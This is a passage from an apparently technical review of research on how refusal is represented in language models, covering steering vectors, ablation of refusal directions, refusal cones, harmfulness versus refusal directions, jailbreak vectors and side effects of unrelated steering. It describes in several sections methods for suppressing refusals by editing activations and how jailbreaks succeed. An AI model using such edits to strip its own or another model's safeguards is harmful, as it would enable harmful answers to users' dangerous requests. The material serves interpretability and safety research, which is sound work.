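The experimenters also blocked parts of the route while the models wrote their own answers. To freeze where the heads attend, they ran the model without the vector on the text so far, saved the attention weights, and reused them in the steered run. They froze what the heads copy in the same way. Two narrower tests removed only the vector's direct contribution, one to the heads' values and the other to the MLPs' inputs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of harmless requests answered with the vector added, then the percentage of harmful requests answered with it subtracted. Effective steering makes the first number low and the second high. The last column gives the average loss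 in percentage points.

| Blocked | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 80 | 3 / 85 | 2 / 83 | – |
| Where heads look | 3 / 74 | 14 / 70 | 7 / 70 | 8.8 |
| What heads copy | 57 / 6 | 99 / 25 | 49 / 33 | 64.0 |
| Vector's direct contribution to values | 35 / 20 | 89 / 47 | 19 / 37 | 47.0 |
| Vector's direct contribution to MLPs | 29 / 57 | 53 / 9 | 62 / 50 | 45.2 |

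The information that attention heads copy clearly matters much more than which tokens they attend to, and most of that effect comes directly from the vector. But the average loss of 8.8 points is smaller than the losses on harmful requests, which are 15 points in Llama and 13 in Qwen. The frozen attention weights also come from a run whose input includes the steered answer so far, so attention can still respond to refusal words the model has already written.

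The circuits show the same pattern. Queries and keys receive 69–81% of all connections after the edit but only 0–8% of the most important ones, while MLPs receive 50–56% of the most important ones. Cheng and colleagues did not closely examine what the MLPs do with the vector, so about half of the route is still unexplained.

The result may also be specific to this kind of edit. *Don't Lose Focus* studies a method that adds a vector only to the queries, so it can act only by changing the attention weights, and the paper describes the method as highly effective. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a finding closer to the refusal result: near the end of the model, a vector trained to improve reasoning worked equally well whether it was added before or after a layer's attention part. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and at one layer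 per model, chosen because the difference-in-means vector worked best there.

### Reading what the heads copy

The prompt affects the size of a head's copy of *s* but not its direction, so the direction can be computed without running the model on any text. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting vector the head's steering value vector. They compute it by multiplying each entry of *s* by a fixed weight from the rescaling step, then multiplying the result by the matrices the head uses to compute and write values.

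They interpreted these vectors with the logit lens, which treats a vector as if it were the model's final activation and lists the tokens it would make most likely. For one trained refusal vector in Gemma, the vector itself gave meaningless tokens such as "httphttps". One head's copy of it gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and another head's copy gave "seriously" and "NEVER". The first head produced words for forbidding with all three refusal vectors they tried in Gemma. Another head's copy gave words related to harm only after they reversed its sign, which suggests this head works against the others.

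The experimenters picked these words by hand from each head's top 20, and the full lists are less coherent. One head whose selected words are "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant" also has "ciudad" (Spanish for "city") and the programming term "jButton" among its top tokens. The logit lens also skips the later layers, which may use the copied vector for something other than producing those words. The decomposition is exact for the vector's direct effect, but the interpretation of individual heads is much less certain.

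### Different vectors with similar effects

In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared the difference in means with two trained vectors. One was trained to raise the probability of the desired answers, and the other to raise it relative to undesired answers. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of 84° to 65°). Yet their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector recovered most of another vector's effect. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

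Two vectors can point in very different directions and still have the same effect. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.10, but their effects are identical if later layers use only the first entry. Refusal vectors may similarly share a small component that later layers use, and the rest of each vector may make little difference. However, the three vectors were not fully independent. The experimenters obtained answers to harmful requests by steering with the difference-in-means vector, and the training data for the other two vectors included those answers.

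Steering remained almost as effective when most of a vector's entries were set to zero, leaving only those where a given change had the largest estimated effect on the steered predictions. This removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. In Gemma, the model answered 80% of harmful requests with the full difference-in-means vector and 77% with 84% of the vector's entries removed. Removing the same number of entries at random reduced the share answered to 12%. The entries that remained in the three vectors overlapped more than chance would predict.

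Suppressing refusals took fewer of the vector's entries than causing them. With 9 of its 3,072 entries left, Llama's difference-in-means vector still made the model answer 83% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, compared with 87% for the full vector. But adding those 9 entries rarely caused refusals, and the model still answered 95.5% of harmless requests. Removing entries also made steering more disruptive to Gemma's predictions of general text. Its perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 84% of the entries removed.

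### Later layers that move the score back

A shift's effect can also fade in later layers. Xu and colleagues shifted LLaMA-2-7B's activations at a single layer, about a third of the way through the model. The classifier's probability that the request was malicious fell at that layer but rose again over the following layers. When they shifted four consecutive layers, the probability stayed low in later layers. They suggest that later layers correct the edit using other information in the activation, perhaps because different layers represent safety in related but different ways.

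The climb can happen without any layer reacting to the edit. In the earlier toy example, the shift lowered the classifier's score from 5 to −4.6. If each of the next three layers adds 2 to the score, as it would have without the shift, the score reaches 1.4 and the probability returns to 80%. Shifting several layers in a row would then work simply because it cancels each new contribution.

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare the edited run with an unedited one. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) made this comparison after injecting vectors into a model. Over later layers, the cosine similarity between the two runs' activations returned towards 1. Dilution alone could cause this, because both runs keep adding similar material to the residual stream. But the difference along the injected vector also shrank exponentially, so later layers must have written something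 in the opposite direction. For example, if each layer left 80% of the difference, about a third would remain after five layers.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) connects this kind of result to earlier work on self-repair, in which later components compensate when experimenters remove earlier ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the unedited model. Suppose a component always subtracts 30% of a signal, so that a signal of 10 becomes 7 and a signal of 5 becomes 3.5. Halving the signal from 10 to 5 then lowers the output by 3.5 instead of 5, which looks like a repair even though the component is following the same rule as before. The paper's evidence comes from a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right name, so it isn't clear how much of the recovery after refusal edits this explains.

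The recovery is often incomplete. Cheng and colleagues edited only one layer and still got answers to at least 80% of harmful requests. The SCAV shift may be easier to undo because it is the shortest one that reaches its target, which leaves little margin if later layers weaken it.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

A model could fail to refuse a harmful request because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but doesn't act on it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, looks for this distinction in the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last marker of the chat template. The researchers compared requests that the model handled correctly with its mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused. Activations for the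 mistakes were closer to those for equally harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those for requests that got the same response at the last marker.

The difference in means at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone can't show that the directions do different things. To separate them, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

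The harmfulness direction made the model answer "Yes", which is good evidence that it does more than trigger refusals. The evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment unchanged is weaker, because that direction also pushed the answer to "No" for harmful requests and so may make "No" more likely whatever the assessment is. When a reader raised a related objection, the researchers replied that the direction mostly makes refusal words more likely, and that the results would probably be mixed without the two fixed answers.

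*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) shows a clearer contrast in a reasoning model that had to classify requests. Steering the model away from compliance made it answer "I cannot assist", while lowering the perceived harmfulness of the request made it answer that the request was safe. These answers differ in meaning as well as wording, and neither depends on the word "No".

How similar the harm and refusal directions are depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B the two were most alike a little before the middle of the model and nearly orthogonal in late layers. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the vectors attention heads copy contained words for both harm and refusal. An edit near the middle may therefore change both concepts even if its designers meant to change only one.

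If an edit removes only the refusal signal, the information about harm remains available. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies requests by the model's activations at the end of the instruction. Latent Guard was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harmfulness signal also changed little after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. A developer could use such a detector to catch harmful requests that a model fails to refuse, though people running their own copy of the model could leave it out. Editing the harmfulness direction has wider effects, because it also changes how the model answers questions about harm. Such an edit may also generalize less well, since harmfulness directions varied more between categories of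 risk than refusal directions did.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reports a similar gap across languages, where a classifier could often still detect harm in requests that the models answered. Chua and colleagues also found signs of harm in the activations while models wrote harmful answers, even when disguised prompts had hidden the harm at first. They trained models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, in the prompt and during the answer. This cut the average success rate of disguised prompts by a factor of about 4.7 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They did not test the trained models against direct edits to activations or weights, so the method may not protect against steering.

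### How far perceived harm falls when refusal fails

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, measured how the harmfulness signal changes when jailbreaks succeed. They computed a harmfulness vector from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, then took its cosine similarity with activations at the end of each request. Successful jailbreaks lowered this similarity in most of the models, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and least in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not predict success. The jailbreak types they call "distractors" and "poems" tended to lower the similarity most, but in Vicuna 13B they succeeded on 79% and 33% of requests, compared with 97% for the most effective type.

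Cosine similarity is an imperfect measure here because it can fall while the component along the harmfulness vector stays the same. If an activation of length 8 has a component of 4 along that vector, the cosine is 0.5. If unrelated content increases the length to 10 and the component is still 4, the cosine falls to 0.4. Jailbreaks add a lot of text to a request, so part of the drop in similarity may come from this increase in length.

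Ball and colleagues found stronger evidence in a steering experiment. They computed the average change that each type of jailbreak made to activations, called a jailbreak vector, and subtracted it while the model processed jailbreaks that had previously worked. In Vicuna 13B, 2% of them still succeeded, compared with 66% when a random vector was subtracted. When they removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them, 48% succeeded. In Llama 2 13B, the corresponding figures were 0%, 80% and 58%. Most of the vectors' power to restore refusals in these two models therefore depended on the harmfulness component. In MPT 7B, removing that component raised the success rate only from 5% to 7%.

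Ball and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while leaving a strong harmfulness signal. A jailbreak can weaken that signal without erasing it, and different jailbreaks can affect the harmfulness and refusal directions to different degrees. But Ball and colleagues studied jailbreaks, where the prompt makes refusal fail, so their measurements don't show how much a model's representation of harm changes when someone removes its refusal direction.

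## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues claim that a single direction in each of their 13 models is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal", because removing it suppresses refusals and adding it causes them. But they describe their paper as "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction, and they leave open whether it represents refusal, harm or danger.

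Later papers that appear to contradict the single-direction claim often address a different question. The three possible questions are whether one direction is enough to control refusal, whether it is the only direction that can, and whether it accounts for all of refusal inside the model.

A toy model shows how the answers can differ. Suppose an activation has two entries and the model refuses whenever their sum exceeds 3. Harmful requests produce (2, 2) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). Ablating the first axis turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), which sums to only 2, so the model stops refusing. Adding 4 units along the first axis to (0, 0) makes the model refuse. Both interventions also work with the second axis. Either axis is therefore enough to control refusal, even though refusal depends on a single sum.

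### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of averages. Their search starts from a random direction and adjusts it, aiming for a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added, and that makes it answer harmful requests when ablated without changing its answers to harmless ones.

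The tests covered seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Ablating the trained direction worked about as well as ablating the difference in means. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the success rate was 80.3% with the trained direction and 79.7% with the difference in means. Ablating the trained direction also lowered scores less on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 70.8 to 67.9 with the trained direction and to 63.3 with the difference in means.

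They then searched for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few orthogonal vectors of length 1, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, and contains every combination λ₁*b*₁ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. Training adjusts the vectors so that they and random combinations of them control refusal.

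The toy model has a cone of this kind between its two axes. The direction (0.6, 0.8) lies inside it, and ablating that direction turns (2, 2) into (0.32, −0.24), whose components sum to 0.08. The direction (0.8, −0.6) lies outside because its components have opposite signs. Ablating it instead turns (2, 2) into (1.68, 2.24), whose components sum to 3.92, so the model still refuses.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, and the weakest became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions were much worse at five dimensions. The number of dimensions found therefore depends on how weak a direction can be and still qualify. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more entries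 (5,120 in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

The cones show that the difference in means is not the only direction that controls refusal. They are weaker evidence that refusal has several mechanisms, because the toy model has a two-dimensional cone but only one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues trained every direction on the same example answers, which they had produced by steering with the difference in means. They acknowledge that using the same answers may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

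A further experiment suggests that the directions differ in their effects. For each harmful request to Gemma 2 2B, the researchers tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful result. With few attempts, this worked better than ablating one trained direction and sampling the same number of answers, but when there were many attempts, the randomness of sampling mattered more than the choice of direction.

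### How orthogonal directions interact

As with partial orthogonalization, ablating one direction leaves the component along an orthogonal direction unchanged only at the point of the edit. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along each of two orthogonal directions, *v* and *r*, and the next layer adds half of the *v* component to the *r* component. The *r* component rises to 3 without an edit, but stays at 2 if experimenters ablate *v* first.

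Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They trained a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers.

An earlier, informal experiment found that orthogonal vectors can also have similar effects later in the model. Adding either of two orthogonal vectors at an early layer of a chat model got it to answer requests it would normally refuse. The resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over all tokens and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's answer. The average for all pairs of vectors from the same search was 0.25, so part of the similarity is probably unrelated to refusal.

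Hundreds of orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. Another informal experiment, on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, started with a vector that made the model answer in code. A program then searched for more vectors, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones, that caused the same change eight layers later. More than 800 of them made the model write code, in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

One possible explanation is that each of these vectors has a small component along a single "code" direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between a set of orthogonal vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors share this equally, each has a cosine of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The vectors were about 20 units long, so their components along the code direction would be at most about 0.7. A random vector of that length typically has a component of 20/√2048, or about 0.44, which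 is not much smaller. A shared component therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole result. More probably, the nonlinear layers in between turn many different inputs into similar outputs, and the search selected for inputs that have this effect. The new vectors were also less efficient than the original, which was only 7 units long. Those the experimenter tried shortening to that length had no effect.

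Orthogonal directions can still interact, so Wollschläger and colleagues defined a stricter condition called representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other at any layer considered. The researchers added a penalty for such changes to their training and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-in-means direction and of one another.

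These directions were generally weaker, and each new one tended to work less well than the last. Prompts optimised to suppress the first one got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did. But in Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of the directions together steadily raised the success rate, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

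Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms, but the evidence only fits that conclusion and doesn't establish it. In the toy model, ablating one axis lowers the sum to 2 and ablating both lowers it to 0, so combining edits helps even when there is only one decision. Representational independence also concerns only the chosen directions, so two directions that never affect each other could still both influence a third that determines the answer. This is a real possibility because Cheng and colleagues found that dissimilar refusal vectors work through largely the same connections.

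*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general reason why a model's behaviour can't identify a unique steering direction. A small edit *v* changes the scores of possible next tokens by approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* contains the effect of each activation entry on each score. If another vector *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ change the scores equally. The argument is sound where such vectors exist, but *J* varies with the prompt, so a vector with no effect on one prompt may affect another.

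The experiments covered five traits, including formality and sentiment but not refusal. Adding a random orthogonal vector to a steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, but the random vectors had length 1, which may be short compared with the steering vectors. Two sentiment vectors for Llama also had similar effects despite pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but this could also happen if neither vector had much effect.

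### How many dimensions are enough

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* addresses the question of sufficiency directly. It defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions, *t*, that gives reliable control. Together these directions span a steering subspace, to which experimenters can add vectors or which they can ablate as a whole. Let *S*(*k*) be the steerability score with *k* directions, measured separately for adding and for ablating. Two conditions must hold for both:

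- **Monotonicity:** up to *t*, another direction never lowers the score, so *S*(*k* + 1) ≥ *S*(*k*) for *k* < *t*.
- **Saturation:** beyond *t*, more directions make little difference, so *S*(*k*) ≈ *S*(*t*) for *k* ≥ *t*.

If one, two, three and four directions gave scores of 40%, 70%, 90% and 91%, the dimensionality would be 3. Scores that stayed at 10% would also satisfy both conditions, so the requirement of reliable control is essential, although the paper sets no numerical threshold for it.

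The experimenters computed the difference in Llama-3.1-8B's and Qwen2.5-3B's activations between the harmful and harmless requests in each of 200 pairs. They extracted one, two, three or five directions from these differences using three methods: clustering the differences and averaging each cluster, principal component analysis (PCA), and singular value decomposition (SVD), which resembles PCA but doesn't subtract the average first. With a single cluster, the first method gives the ordinary difference in means.

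For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough. Adding it scored close to the best result for addition, and ablating it suppressed refusals of harmful requests. All three methods found an effective direction in Qwen, but only clustering and SVD did in Llama. PCA may have failed there because it subtracts the average. If the differences are (5, 1) and (5, −1), their average points along the first axis, but subtracting it leaves variation only along the second.

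The results were very different when the model was instructed to refuse everything. The experimenters computed directions for these refusals from 200 harmless questions, each paired with a refusing answer and a helpful one. Even five directions didn't control the refusals reliably. Ablating them had little effect on refusals in Llama and damaged the text Qwen produced. The directions from safety refusals didn't work well on instructed refusals either.

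The paper interprets this as a sign that instructed refusal has a richer geometry. But these directions come from activations at the end of completed answers, whereas the model has to decide whether to refuse before it starts writing. They may therefore represent what a finished refusal looks like instead of what causes one. A model that obeys an instruction to refuse may also rely on its general ability to follow instructions, which would explain why removing the relevant directions damages other text. The experiment shows that five directions found this way are not enough, but it does not rule out that a better method could find a single direction that is.

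### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as when information is missing or they can't open an attached recording. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance. Seven involve safety or content rules, including mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The other four are responses to incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, unsupported tasks, and questions that treat the model as a person.

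In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, but it ranged from −0.06 for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals to 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes. Directions computed from separate samples of the same kind of request had similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences. Topic may explain some of them, since the kinds of request differ in topic as well as in the reason for refusing.

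When Joad and colleagues added these directions at high strength, most had the same effect. In Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, compared with 50% of each before steering. This similarity is partly a ceiling effect. At a lower strength, the direction for help with crimes made Gemma refuse all the harmless requests, but the one for incomplete questions made it refuse only 47%. In Qwen-7B, the incomplete-question direction had almost no effect even at the strength used for the main results.

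The directions did change how models refused. Gemma normally refuses to explain how to steal money on the grounds that stealing is wrong. With the incomplete-question direction added, it replied, "I can't understand what you're saying". For each direction, a judge model sorted 25 steered refusals by the reason given. In Gemma, all the refusals from the direction for questions that treat the model as a person cited its limited abilities, while all those from the direction for unqualified professional advice cited safety or ethics. The distinction was weaker in the other two models, and most directions in Qwen produced refusals based on safety.

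In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) measured this change of style more precisely in Gemma-2-9B. They added a harmful-content direction while the model answered questions about its own instructions, most of which it declined with or without the edit. Words about harm and safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random vectors of the same size. The reverse edit had a much smaller effect. The test used only ten questions, but all ten changed in the same way.

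Ablation separates the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety refusals, Gemma still refused 0–15% of the requests it had previously refused in the seven safety categories, but 34–45% in the other four. They conclude that the other kinds of refusal have components outside the safety direction. But some of the remaining refusals may not depend on any refusal direction. A model that can't open a recording still can't after the edit, and the classifier that labelled the responses sometimes counted a request for clarification as a refusal.

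The researchers also ablated directions computed from different sets of prompts and tested each on all 11 kinds of request. The table gives the percentage of previously refused requests that the model no longer refused.

| Prompts used to compute the direction | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind at a time, lowest to highest | 1–92 | 14–40 | 0–14 |
| Equal mix of all 11 kinds, average of five samples | 35 | 38 | 46 |
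| Mix of short, clearly refused requests, average of five samples | 51 | 66 | 79 |
| Selected requests from one safety dataset | 87 | 61 | 76 |

Joad and colleagues argue that mixing all 11 kinds gives a direction that works broadly because it captures a component they share. The paper's main table lists 87%, 70% and 81% for this mix, but the detailed results show those figures for the selected safety requests in Qwen and for the best samples of short requests in the other two models. The equal mix did much worse.

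The direction from the selected safety requests also weakens the argument, because it worked well without any mixing. It stopped 76% of Gemma's refusals, while a direction from a different selection of prompts in the same dataset stopped only 2%. Wollschläger and colleagues report that difference-in-means ablation succeeded on 79% of harmful requests in the same model. The poor results for directions from a single kind of request may therefore be due more to the choice of prompts than to the number of refusal mechanisms.

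### A shared core with specific parts

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why such different directions act alike. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set, here 16,384. Each vector is called a latent and often corresponds to a recognisable feature of the text. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered.

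One proposal is that every kind of refusal uses a shared core of latents plus some specific to that kind. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the core, the second is specific to safety refusals, and the third is specific to refusals of incomplete questions. The safety direction is then (1, 1, 0) and the incomplete-question direction is (1, 0, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one raises the core by the same amount, so both cause refusals, while the specific entries affect the wording. Ablating the safety direction reduces (1, 1, 0) to zero but turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), which keeps half of its core. This structure reproduces the main results for both adding and ablating.

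The evidence for a shared core is mixed. In a middle layer of Gemma, 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds of refusal. But according to Khindkar and Povarova, an autoencoder of this size at the same layer uses only about 91 latents for each activation. The lists of 1,000 therefore probably include many rarely active latents, and the overlap may exaggerate how much the important ones are shared.

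Steering gives better evidence. Adding the average of the top ten latents for a given kind of refusal raised Gemma's refusals of harmful requests from 50% to between 71% and 100%, while random latents had much weaker effects. A shared latent can still mean different things in different datasets. Using the prompts that most activated one shared latent, a language model labelled it as requests for malware and private information in the crime data, and as requests to translate attached media in the data on unsupported tasks.

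Khindkar and Povarova tested the specific parts by switching off 250 latents at a time. Switching off those for harmful content lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model itself at 100%. Switching off the latents for self-reference lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and left 95% of the refusals of harmful requests in place. However, most of the drop to 35% came from the model replacing formal refusals with evasive answers that disclosed little more. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts per category.

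Mistaken refusals of harmless requests also suggest that refusal involves more than the usual direction. Joad and colleagues found a direction by comparing harmless requests that Gemma refused with harmless requests it answered. Its cosine similarity with the usual direction, which comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, was only about 0.10. If both directions mainly represented the decision to refuse, they should be much more alike. The usual direction probably contains a lot of information about harm.

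*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for mistaken refusals need more principal components to account for 80% of their variation than activations for refusals of harmful requests. This difference could reflect more varied prompts among the mistaken refusals. The number of components needed to describe a set of activations may also differ from the number needed to control refusal.

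### Where the findings conflict

Most of these results are compatible if the three questions are kept separate. One direction can be enough to control safety refusals even if hundreds of others would also work and the model represents different reasons for refusing. Arditi and colleagues' experiments support only the claim that one direction is enough. Calling that direction "necessary" is misleading if it suggests that no other direction would work.

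Studies partly disagree on whether extra directions improve control over refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found little benefit, while Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating four or more independent directions worked better than ablating the difference in means. The studies used different models and different methods for finding the extra directions. The first took them from the main patterns in a set of activation differences, and the second trained each direction for its effect on refusal. Extra directions can explain more of the variation between prompts without adding any control.

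The disagreement about mechanisms is harder to settle, because the experiments so far don't clearly show whether several directions feed one decision or the model reaches a refusal by several separate routes. Instructed refusals would be a useful test case. If gradient descent found a single direction that controlled them without damaging other text, the failure of the five-dimensional subspaces would reflect how the experimenters chose the directions, and we would not need a richer geometry to explain instructed refusal.

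## How shifts along unrelated directions change refusals

Developers steer models for many purposes unrelated to refusals, such as changing the tone or format of an answer. The vectors they use can still change how often a model refuses, and so can vectors made of random numbers. A developer who only wants tidier output may therefore weaken a model's safeguards without noticing.

### Random vectors and vectors for harmless concepts

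Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, first released in 2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, measured how shifts along unrelated directions change refusals in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Falcon3 and Falcon-H1 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, all of which the models refused without steering. At one layer, they added a vector to the activations of every token except the special markers. A judge model counted only coherent, harmful answers as compliance. The researchers checked 100 of its positive verdicts by hand and found that 94 were right.

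Random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt. With 1,000 random vectors per model, compliance averaged 4.6% over all prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. In another test, with strengths chosen to have the most effect on one prompt, compliance reached 5.7% in Falcon3-7B and about 25% in Llama-3.1-70B, so a larger model was not necessarily safer. The vectors were long compared with the activations, but they did little general damage. At the strength used for the main test, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1%. A control with only a few random vectors could miss an effect of 4% or 5%.

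The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature for Portuguese made the model write in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it had refused. On a single test prompt, features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did, but over all 100 prompts the average was again 4.6%. The paper's text reports that 353 features worked on at least five prompts, compared with 387 random vectors, although a caption gives 668 for the features. The evidence that features are more dangerous than random vectors is therefore weak, but features with harmless labels can clearly still make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

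It is hard to predict which prompts a vector will affect. The most effective feature, labelled as modal verbs, worked on 35 of the 100 prompts. A feature's success on a prompt about one kind of harm was little help in predicting whether it would work on another kind. This makes screening difficult, because a vector that works on 5 of 100 prompts has a 58% chance of passing a check on 10 of them chosen at random, by working on none of the 10.

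Some features weaken refusals on more prompts than others. If each feature had an independent 4.6% chance of getting the model to comply with each prompt, only about 9 of the 1,000 would have failed on all 100 prompts, but 183 did. Korznikov and colleagues also combined random vectors into a single vector that, in most models, weakened refusals on many prompts they had not used to build it.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, tested vectors that a developer might want to use. They computed one from ordinary requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. It raised the share of valid JSON in Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers from 61% to 74%, but also raised the rate of harmful answers to 400 HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%. Random vectors had effects of similar size in other models, so this result doesn't show that formatting has any special connection to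 refusal.

A second vector, meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests, lowered those refusals in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 0% but raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. This is less surprising than the JSON result because the researchers computed the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant answers. Although all the requests in its training data were harmless, the vector still contained the difference between refusing and complying.

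### Vectors for ordinary behaviours

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied nine vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They computed each vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers, one with the trait and one without it. They tested the vectors on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

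On plain harmful prompts, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the researchers wrapped the same prompts in a simple template designed to discourage refusals, the increases often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. Steering towards coordination with other AI systems lowered it, which is harder to explain by what the trait means.

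A template could make the effect so much larger by bringing a prompt's refusal score closer to the threshold at which the model refuses. As a toy example, suppose a model refuses whenever the score exceeds 3. A harmful prompt scores 10 on its own and 4 in a template. A steering vector that lowers the score by 2 leaves the plain prompt at 8, so the model still refuses it. The same vector lowers the prompt in the template to 2, so the model answers.

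Xiong and colleagues found that steering also strengthened attacks that repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the model's responses. The success rate of one such attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 77% to 89% with the JSON vector and to 95% with the compliance vector. The success rates of two other attacks rose by 4 to 14 points, but they were measured on only 50 requests, so a 4-point increase is a difference of two requests.

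### Whether overlap with the refusal direction explains the effect

These vectors may change refusals because they overlap with the refusal direction, *r*. If *v* is a steering vector and *r* has length 1, adding *v* changes an activation's component along *r* by *v*·*r*. A vector for sycophancy could reduce refusals simply because *v*·*r* is negative.

Li and colleagues compared each vector's cosine similarity to *r* with how quickly attack success rose with steering strength. For one of their two templates, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed away from refusal and less often with vectors that pointed towards it. The smallest Qwen model was the exception, but it followed the pattern on plain prompts and with the other template. Overlap with *r* also predicted false refusals of harmless prompts. In the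 Qwen models, a vector aligned with *r* sharply increased these refusals, while one that opposed *r* reduced them. These correlations are strong, but each is based on nine vectors that fell into two groups, so they are weaker evidence than the same correlation across hundreds of varied vectors.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't explain their results. The 30 features that worked on the most prompts had an average cosine similarity to that direction of only 0.027, close to what random vectors would have. If these features worked by opposing refusal, their similarities should all be negative, but four of the seven that the paper lists individually are positive.

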